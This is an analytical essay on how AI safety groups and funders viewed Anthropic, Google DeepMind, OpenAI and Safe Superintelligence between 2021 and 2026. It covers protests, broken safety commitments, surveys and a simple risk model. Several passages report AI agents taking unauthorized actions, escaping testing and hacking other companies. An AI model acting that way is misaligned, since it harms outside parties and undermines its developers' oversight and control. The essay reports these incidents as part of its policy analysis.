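OpenAI briefly seemed to have replaced Anthropic as the more cautious company, though the difference between them was smaller than it looked. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI had acted while Anthropic was saying that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic revealed about two weeks later that it had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions.

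The Center for AI Safety covered the summer's incidents together in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, reporting under one heading that both companies' models had escaped testing and hacked other companies. The Center would probably have separated the two stories more if it saw Anthropic as the safe exception.

### PauseAI and Google's missing safety report

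PauseAI held its largest protest before 2026 outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025, demanding that Google keep its promises about safety reporting. Mikhail Samin's case against Anthropic is also about promises, but PauseAI could cite a signed public document.

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and 13 other organizations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Two of the eight commitments, both reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), concern outsiders' role in risk assessment. Under the first, companies would assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under the eighth, they would explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing those risks.

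On 25 March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably the most capable model then available, without a safety report. Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no report because the release was experimental, although Google had already offered the model free to all its users. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that Google had apparently also broken a promise to the US government. The first report appeared 22 days after the release and did not mention outside testing. An update on 28 April referred to external testers but did not name them.

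PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* concludes that Google violated the spirit of the first commitment and explicitly broke the eighth. That distinction is fair. The first commitment requires companies to assess risks before release but sets no deadline for publishing the results, and the phrase "as appropriate" gives them wide discretion over outside tests. The eighth is clearer, and when journalists asked Google directly whether governments were involved, it still did not say.

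PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) lists three demands:

- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timeline for the safety reports on future models.
- It should name the government agencies and independent groups that test each model, and say when they do so.

PauseAI said its ultimate goal was still a moratorium on frontier development. Google could have met all three demands without slowing down, so a supporter of responsible development could have joined the protest.

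In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI UK (2025) accusing Google of failing to honour the commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It then told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

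Google's reply therefore gave much of the missing explanation, but it came five months late and through a journalist. It also weakened the impression that a government body had checked the model before the public used it. The commitments did not strictly require such a check, but most readers of Google's statement would probably have assumed that one had taken place.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group targeted Google because it was nearby, and that the group was also worried about other companies' apparent violations. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4. PauseAI's choice of Google is therefore poor evidence that it thought Google was worse than its rivals. Miller concluded that voluntary commitments do not work and that governments should replace them with regulation.

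### The hunger strike in London

Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind in early September 2025, while Guido Reichstadter was on hunger strike outside Anthropic. Sheremet pointed out that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi soon stopped on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode, and that Sheremet planned to continue.

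Trazzi asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi made the same conditional demand of Anthropic in March 2026, so Reichstadter's greater demand of Anthropic does not mean that campaigners were easier on Google.

Samin, who published his case against Anthropic two months later, criticized the strikes. He thought a hunger strike works only if the public sees its target as a villain for refusing, and that companies would not give in to a few outsiders. Trazzi answered that this applied mostly to the strike at Anthropic, and that he had not tried to make Hassabis a villain. Samin replied that in that case a hunger strike was the wrong method. He also thought the pledge would be useful only as a statement of DeepMind's position, because the other companies would almost certainly not agree to halt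 unless the US government made them.

Another participant, also sceptical of hunger strikes, called the demand very smart because DeepMind would give up almost nothing by accepting it, since the condition would probably never be met, and campaigners would still have a public victory. Both points also apply to Anthropic's June 2026 offer, which gave campaigners something to quote without requiring the company to stop.

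DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the strike, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*. Trazzi later said that some DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally. A promise from Hassabis might not have lasted long, because a parent company can change who runs its lab. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 he handed the day-to-day running of DeepMind to an executive who answers directly to Google's chief executive.

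### Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI's list of directors in early 2018 included both Karnofsky and Ilya Sutskever. In June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, and that selling nothing before then would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. It also planned to improve capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them.

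This plan deals with one of the main complaints about Anthropic. A company with no products does not provoke its rivals by releasing better models, and its staff do not have to choose between a safety measure and next quarter's sales. Critics who wanted Anthropic to keep its best models for research should find this attractive. But investors still have to pay for computing power and may eventually expect a return. The public also learns less about a system it cannot use, and the company cannot learn from everyday use that its safety methods are failing.

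The halt groups' general arguments give little reason to exempt Safe Superintelligence. MIRI's main concern is that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals, which is true whether or not the developer has customers. FLI's proposed prohibition would apply to the company's only intended product. ControlAI wants governments to restrict development as well as releases, and a developer that plans to release nothing until it has superintelligence is the clearest example of why. These conclusions follow from the groups' general positions and are not judgments of the company's behavior.

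Supporters of careful developers have a harder judgment to make about Safe Superintelligence. It could set an example for other companies, as Anthropic hopes to, only if it published its safety research before finishing its product. Otherwise, its main advantage over a careless developer would be freedom from commercial pressure, which would matter only if it knew how to use the extra time.

### OpenAI in 2017 and Anthropic in 2021

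Bensinger's main lesson from OpenAI is that Open Philanthropy and its allies are bad at distinguishing a company that is "marginally better" than its rivals from one that is good enough to succeed. He thinks Anthropic may be slightly better than OpenAI, and OpenAI slightly better than DeepMind, but he does not think either difference settles whether anyone should support the better company.

He is right that the comparison is too narrow. A donor who asks only whether a new company is more careful than the leading one can answer yes every time and still help to create a race among several companies. In 2017 the donor also needed to ask whether the world was better off with both OpenAI and DeepMind than with DeepMind alone. In 2021 the equivalent question was whether Anthropic's improvements to the field would outweigh the acceleration caused by its competition.

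The arguments for the two investments were otherwise very similar. Both rested on the assumptions that powerful AI was coming anyway and that those who built it would have more influence than those who only studied its dangers. Defenders of each investment have said that the company would have found the money elsewhere. The personal ties also overlapped. Dustin Moskovitz funded both companies early on, and the Amodeis moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

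OpenAI's backers were better protected than Anthropic's in one respect. Open Philanthropy got a director with specific responsibility for safety, and it published the questions it would ask before renewing the grant. The shares FTX bought in Anthropic in 2022 carried no votes, and shareholders have no natural point, like the end of a three-year grant, at which to reconsider their support.

Anthropic has since tried to create more lasting protection through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect a majority of the board, which a single director could not do. But OpenAI's nonprofit board had even more direct power, and when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, he returned within days. Formal control may not be enough if staff and investors side with the chief executive, and the Trust has not faced a comparable public test.

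The strongest difference in Anthropic's favour is that its leaders gave up senior jobs at a leading lab, and several former employees say they did so mainly over safety. OpenAI's founders had made no such choice when Open Philanthropy backed them. But the departure does not show that Anthropic's leaders would give up their own company's lead, and some of them had helped OpenAI scale its models quickly.

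Investors in 2021 also had much better evidence about the technology. When Open Philanthropy made its grant, nobody had trained a model like GPT-3, and the claim that safety research would need frontier models was mostly a prediction. By 2021, GPT-3 and the scaling laws had made Anthropic's research plan more convincing, but had also made it easier to foresee the danger of another well-funded competitor. Anthropic's first investors could also see that OpenAI had created a for-profit company within four years of its founding, which was a good reason to get firmer protections than a shared concern about safety.

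## What divides the positions, and how they moved from 2021 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2026, some of Anthropic's early supporters became more critical of it, and Anthropic itself began to ask for slower progress. MIRI's position also changed a lot, for reasons largely unrelated to Anthropic. A blank in the table below means the group did not yet exist or left no clear public record of its position in those years.

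| Group | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Builds large models in order to study them, and holds back the first Claude | Promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind | Wants development paced, opposes a stop and delays one model |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Invests | | Asks Anthropic and its rivals to slow down |
| Jaan Tallinn | Leads the first round and joins the second | | |
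| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | | | Denies in 2026 that it is the "Anthropic Foundation" |
| 80,000 Hours | | Lists lab jobs as an important option, then grows warier | Recommends some safety roles and warns against most other jobs |
| Center for AI Safety | | | Organizes a coalition that says Anthropic is not a safe lab |
| MIRI | Looks for a new plan after its research programme fails | Campaigns for a worldwide shutdown | Still wants a halt, with an "off switch" as a fallback |
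| FLI | | Asks for a pause of at least six months | Wants superintelligence prohibited and self-improvement limited at once |
| ControlAI | | Proposes a prohibition with an initial term of twenty years | Still wants a prohibition |
| PauseAI | | Calls for a temporary pause | Wants a binding treaty and does not ask any company to stop alone |
| Stop AI | | Wants a permanent ban | Still wants a permanent ban |

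Moskovitz is the clearest case of a supporter who changed his mind about Anthropic. The New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine reproduces mentions several posts before his November statement in which he worried that AI was advancing too quickly for society to control. Tallinn defended his investment in 2025, between the periods in the table, but did not claim to know that it had done good.

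Anthropic seems to have reversed direction within a year. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise that it would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if its rivals continued. By September it wanted limits on the whole industry. Both decisions follow from a belief that restraint works only if competitors also show it, so the company's reasoning may have changed less than its positions. Its six-week delay in November fits that belief less well, since no rival had agreed to a similar delay.

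ControlAI, PauseAI and Stop AI have kept roughly the goals they started with. Their consistency is weak evidence that they were right, because people founded these groups to campaign for a halt, and a member who stopped supporting one would probably leave. MIRI's change is more informative, since its leaders gave up on a plan they had worked on for most of two decades.

### Events that coincided with the changes

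Much of the movement happened in a few periods. In spring 2023, around the release of GPT-4, FLI published its letter and Yudkowsky called for a moratorium. In spring 2024, the departures from OpenAI led 80,000 Hours to revise its advice about all frontier companies, including Anthropic.

The third period began in April 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) starts its account on 7 April, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, could find and exploit security flaws in popular software. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic made its conditional offer to pause in June, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked other companies.

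A week later, employees of several frontier companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had 1,171 signatures. It asked only for the means to slow down, so people could sign it whether or not they thought it was time to do so.

Anthropic's staff were the most likely to sign the open letter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, or 9.8 percent of its staff, against 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Anthropic's employees may worry more, or they may only have felt safer signing a letter that their company's co-founders had also signed.

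On 12 September, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing within nine hours of its release. Musk had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that data centres were unpopular, that the midterm elections were 51 days away and that legislators had begun to think cracking down on AI would win votes. The executives may have been frightened by the technology, by the prospect of harsher laws, or by both, and the timing does not show which.

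David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". OpenAI's training halt later that month and Anthropic's delay in November partly met his challenge, though both were short.

### The disagreements behind the stances

Four questions account for most of the differences between these groups:

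- How hard is alignment?
- Can governments achieve a halt?
- How much does one more developer speed up the race?
- Will a company keep promises that cost it a lot of money?

On alignment, people who agree that the danger is severe can still disagree about whether a careful developer reduces it. MIRI thinks care makes almost no difference, because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals. Adam Gleave, one of 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, called it "an open question" whether a reasonably careful company would be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

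A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an October 2025 post on LessWrong, broke this disagreement into smaller ones. People disagree about whether AI systems resist correction more as they become more capable, whether developers could stop before that happens, and how suddenly AI will improve. Some think that an AI that cared about people only slightly would leave them the solar system, because it would give up very little by doing so.

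The commenter knew MIRI's arguments but was still no more than about 75 percent sure of any of these points. Three independent claims that are each 75 percent likely have about a 42 percent chance of all being true. These claims are probably not independent, which would make the combined figure higher, but if the conclusion depends on several of them, moderate doubts about each can still add up to considerable doubt about the conclusion. The commenter had also taken people through the whole argument piece by piece and found that they usually rejected a few pieces, so at least some of them disagree with MIRI after hearing its case.

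China is the main obstacle to achieving a halt. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. MIRI agrees that a halt by the United States alone would not be enough and concludes that any agreement has to include China. Amodei and MIRI disagree about whether the American and Chinese governments would sign such an agreement and could enforce it.

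Some people think leaders will agree to a halt only after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do. They would rather have a careful company race to build a system capable of that demonstration, then use its lead to rally governments. For them, doubt about an early halt is a reason to support Anthropic. Their plan requires the company to recognize when its system is dangerous enough to frighten governments but not to cause a catastrophe, and to stop there.

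The question of how one more developer affects the race has changed since 2021, when Anthropic was a new company that investors could plausibly describe as replaceable. By 2026 its rivals were responding to its essays within hours, and it probably had more power to speed up or slow down the race.

Critics also disagree about which of a company's employees speed up the race. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn those models into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas for building those capabilities. If these effects are large, safety roles and capabilities roles differ less than 80,000 Hours and Carlsmith assume. The argument is stronger for methods that make a model more useful to customers than for work that mainly shows when a model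 is deceiving its developers.

Promises that require sacrifice matter most to people who think a careful company could make a difference. *Have we already lost?*, another LessWrong post, argues that most of the safety policies that followed Anthropic's were much less strict, and that many never mention withdrawing a dangerous model from use. It adds that xAI had plausibly violated its own policy by early 2026. Other companies therefore seem to have copied the idea of a safety policy more readily than the promise to stop. This weakens Anthropic's claim to lead by example, though its policy also influenced several laws, which a company cannot revise by itself.

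These questions matter more to some positions than to others. Mikhail Samin's criticism of Anthropic is mostly about promises, so a better record of keeping them might change his mind. MIRI would need evidence that someone knew how to align a superintelligence, so better promises would do little to change its position. Tallinn's defence relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic would have found the money anyway. PauseAI's proposal depends on governments being willing to act, although the group argues that public pressure can make them more willing.

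### An illustrative model of the choice

A simple model shows how people who all fear catastrophe can disagree about backing a cautious developer. Its numbers are invented, and nobody in these disputes has endorsed them.

Let h be the chance that governments achieve a halt, and let d be the amount by which backing the developer lowers that chance. If there is no halt, the risk of catastrophe is r₀ without the backing and r₁ with it. The model assumes that a halt removes all the risk. Catastrophe can then happen only if there is no halt, which gives:

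Risk if you oppose the developer = (1 − h) × r₀

Risk if you back the developer = (1 − h + d) × r₁

The table uses h = 0.10 and d = 0.03 throughout, so backing the developer reduces the chance of a halt from 10 to 7 percent.

| r₀ | r₁ | Risk if opposing | Risk if backing | Better choice | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.419 | Backing | 0.100 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.855 | 0.874 | Opposing | 0.010 |
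| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.837 | Backing | 0.050 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.450 | 0.456 | Opposing | 0.018 |

The break-even is the value of d at which the two choices are equally risky. To find it, set them equal:

(1 − h) × r₀ = (1 − h + d) × r₁

Subtracting (1 − h) × r₁ from both sides leaves (1 − h)(r₀ − r₁) = d × r₁, and dividing by r₁ gives:

d = (1 − h)(r₀ − r₁) / r₁

Backing the developer is better than opposing it if the true d is below this break-even value, and worse if d is above it. With risks of 0.50 and 0.45, the break-even value is 0.10, which is the entire chance of a halt. Someone who believes those numbers would lose nothing by backing the developer, even if that made a halt impossible. With risks of 0.95 and 0.94, backing is slightly worse than opposing if it lowers the chance of a halt by one percentage point.

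Whether someone should back the developer depends mostly on the proportion of the risk it removes, not just on how pessimistic they are. In the last two rows, a person who expects disaster should still back the developer if it cuts the risk from 0.95 to 0.90, while someone who sees even odds of survival should oppose it if it cuts the risk only from 0.50 to 0.49. People who give the same probability of doom can still disagree about what proportion of it the developer removes.

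The choice also depends on how likely a halt seems. Suppose h is 0.40 and backing the developer still removes three-tenths of that chance, so d is 0.12. With risks of 0.50 and 0.45, opposing the developer gives an overall risk of 0.300 and backing it gives 0.324. A person who becomes more optimistic that governments will achieve a halt could therefore turn against Anthropic without changing their opinion of the company.

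The model can also include broken promises. In an example where h and d remain at 0.10 and 0.03, the risk is 0.45 if the developer keeps its promises and 0.50 if it abandons them. Backing the developer is then better only if it is more than about 32 percent likely to keep them.

The model leaves out a great deal. A cautious developer might make a halt more likely by publishing evidence of danger or helping to build the means of verification, and d would then be negative. If backing the developer raised the chance of a halt from 10 to 13 percent, even the person with risks of 0.95 and 0.94 should prefer backing, since the total risk would fall from 0.855 to 0.818. The developer might also speed up the race, which would make d larger by leaving governments less time to agree on a halt, and could push r₁ above r₀. If r₁ is above r₀, backing is worse unless it makes a halt more likely.

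A halt would not remove all risk either. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) gives an example in which dangers other than AI carry a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe each year and building superintelligence now carries a 10 percent risk. Waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk from the other dangers, so it lowers total risk only if the risk from AI falls below 9 percent in the meantime. This assumes that superintelligence would end the other dangers. Michael Dickens, who took part in the same discussion, thought it very unclear whether AI would reduce or increase them.

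The model also treats investing in a company, working there and praising it as the same act. A safety researcher might reduce r₁ with little effect on the chance of a halt, while a donor who tells politicians that a halt is impossible might make one less likely with little effect on r₁. Someone can also work at Anthropic while campaigning for a treaty, as its employees could if they followed Samin's advice to press for stronger governance.

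### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025, Max Tegmark of FLI divided the AI safety community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* According to Tegmark, Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, so they want their own company or country to build it first. Camp B thinks nobody should race, because the result could be uncontrollable or lead to tyranny or extinction.

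Tegmark saw FLI's new statement against superintelligence as a way to tell the camps apart. Members of both camps, including Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. He offered the new one to the heads of all the American frontier companies, and none signed. He acknowledged that a person's employer does not determine their camp, and mentioned someone at a top company who would have signed but feared for their career.

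He also wrote that Camp A tended to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wanted binding safety standards like those for medicines. By late 2026 this description no longer fitted Anthropic, which was asking for mandatory tests and limits on pace but still opposed a stop.

Several readers on LessWrong objected that they belonged to neither camp. One wanted governments to try hard for global coordination, wanted more safety research in case that failed, and thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. Carlsmith's position is similar, since he supports restraint and went to work at Anthropic. Tegmark's division has no obvious place for such people, and there are enough of them to matter.

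Others refused to sign for reasons mostly unrelated to wanting to race. An OpenAI employee thought the statement was too vague because nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how work on it differs from other AI research. The employee also expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy, making it more dangerous. Another reader would gladly have signed on to the statement's first condition but distrusted the one about public support, because many good policies were unpopular at first.

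In his post, Tegmark anticipated the complaint about definitions, arguing that experts could work out the wording once there was enough political will for a ban, as they had with other laws. That is a fair answer, since a public statement does not need legally precise wording. It does not address the worry about secrecy, which depends on whether governments could detect hidden projects.

Some readers also objected to the title, arguing that asking people to choose a side would harden a disagreement that people could still discuss. One wrote that two incompatible strategies do not create two groups, because most people are confused about a difficult subject and might change their minds. A defender of the post replied that the movement had wrongly treated people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it as allies, and that their plans would lead to very different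 outcomes.

The division into camps is most useful for telling whether someone would support an international prohibition now, but it is a poor guide to what they think of Anthropic. Stop AI, PauseAI and MIRI are all in Camp B but disagree about permanent bans, illegal protest and the value of technical research.

### Plan 1 and Plan 2

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* answers Tegmark by classifying plans instead of people. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race and build an aligned superintelligence later, under better conditions. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible even if the race continues. The post's author is pessimistic about alignment and was moving from research to Plan 1, but thinks the two plans are compatible. A researcher who doubts that governments will agree can still say publicly that an agreement would be good.

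The post also argues that Plan 2 receives far more money, so even someone with more hope for Plan 2 might think another dollar would do more for Plan 1. It gives no figures. PauseAI's small budget is consistent with the claim, but Plan 1's total would also have to include larger groups such as FLI and MIRI.

Part of the reluctance to support Plan 1 may be social. The author distinguishes people who sincerely work on Plan 2 from people who want the status of building superintelligence and have persuaded themselves that they would do it most safely. Because the two groups work together, the sincere people may adopt the others' hostility to a halt. The author feared that Tegmark's question would push the two groups closer together.

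One commenter doubted that Plan 2 had many sincere supporters, and said that anyone who is not trying to stop the race has a reason to want their own side to go faster. Another had talked to several supporters who seemed sincere and found MIRI's arguments unconvincing. The first commenter's point about speed is more important than the dispute about motives. Some work for Plan 2, such as safety research that any developer can use, competes with Plan 1 only for money and people. But Anthropic's version of Plan 2 also includes training stronger models to stay ahead of rivals, which conflicts directly with an attempt to stop the race.

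An individual can therefore combine the plans more easily than Anthropic can, for example by donating to both. Anthropic can help build the means for a halt while it trains new models, as it offered to do in June 2026, but it would have to stop training if Plan 1 succeeded.

### Surveys of the community

The available surveys are useful for checking claims about what "the safety community" believes, although most were small and none asked respondents to judge Anthropic by name.

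The disagreement about alignment is at least as old as Anthropic. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger asked roughly 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk for their estimates, and 44 replied. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had correctly predicted that MIRI respondents would give much higher estimates than everyone else.

By 2023 supporters of caution also disagreed about what had gone wrong. When *Big Picture AI Safety* asked its 17 experts about the movement's mistakes, some said it had encouraged a race by supporting leading AI companies, and others said it had called for an unhelpful pause. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the sample probably understates support for a halt.

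Denkenberger ran two polls on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2025. Of the 39 people who answered a question about policy, 13 percent wanted no one to ever build artificial general intelligence and 26 percent wanted some kind of immediate pause. Another 21 percent wanted a pause after a particular event, such as a disaster, and 31 percent preferred other regulation. Only 5 percent wanted to speed up AI at a safer American lab.

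Yet most of the 27 people who voted on personal conduct thought it acceptable to work at an AI company. Denkenberger put the figure at 67 to 74 percent, depending on how he counted votes between two options. About half of those who found it acceptable also accepted capabilities work. He noted that respondents may have been stricter about policy because that question asked what would be best, while the conduct question asked only what was permissible.

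A matching LessWrong poll, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, drew about 30 voters that month. The most popular policy was an immediate pause if it was global. Voters strongly opposed never building artificial general intelligence, and almost none supported a pause by one country alone. Although these voters would mostly belong to Tegmark's Camp B, they thought it acceptable to take a safety job at a lab, as Carlsmith did that November, or to pay for AI. They did not think it acceptable to invest in AI, as Tallinn had in 2021.

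A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that most of the movement's money and influence was in Camp A, and someone cited the earlier poll in reply. The poll result does not contradict the complaint, because the poll counted a few dozen forum users equally, regardless of their wealth or influence.

The best recent evidence about what senior people think is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026), which covers 59 attendees of a private summit on existential risk who agreed to share their views. They answered in February 2026, before most of that year's incidents. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, but individual estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine people said 70 percent or more.

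Respondents favoured advocacy, policy, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States when asked which fields most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. This suggests that many leaders saw more unmet need in the political work that a halt or slowdown would require. It does not mean that they thought technical research was useless, because the question was about additional money and technical research already receives a lot.

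Attendees' memos for the summit show the same disagreement about alignment. Some thought developers had already fixed many of the worrying signs in recent models, while others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic in more powerful models. They also disagreed about whether having AI systems do alignment research was a real strategy or only a hope.

Critics said the organizers had mostly invited people from one part of the field. One estimated that this part accounted for about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another listed MIRI, PauseAI and Anthropic among the clusters with distinct views, and thought a survey should include the strongest critics from each. An attendee replied that about half of the listed clusters were decently represented. The 25 percent median is therefore a poor summary of the wider movement, and even if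 the organizers had invited every cluster, an average could not show the disagreement between them.
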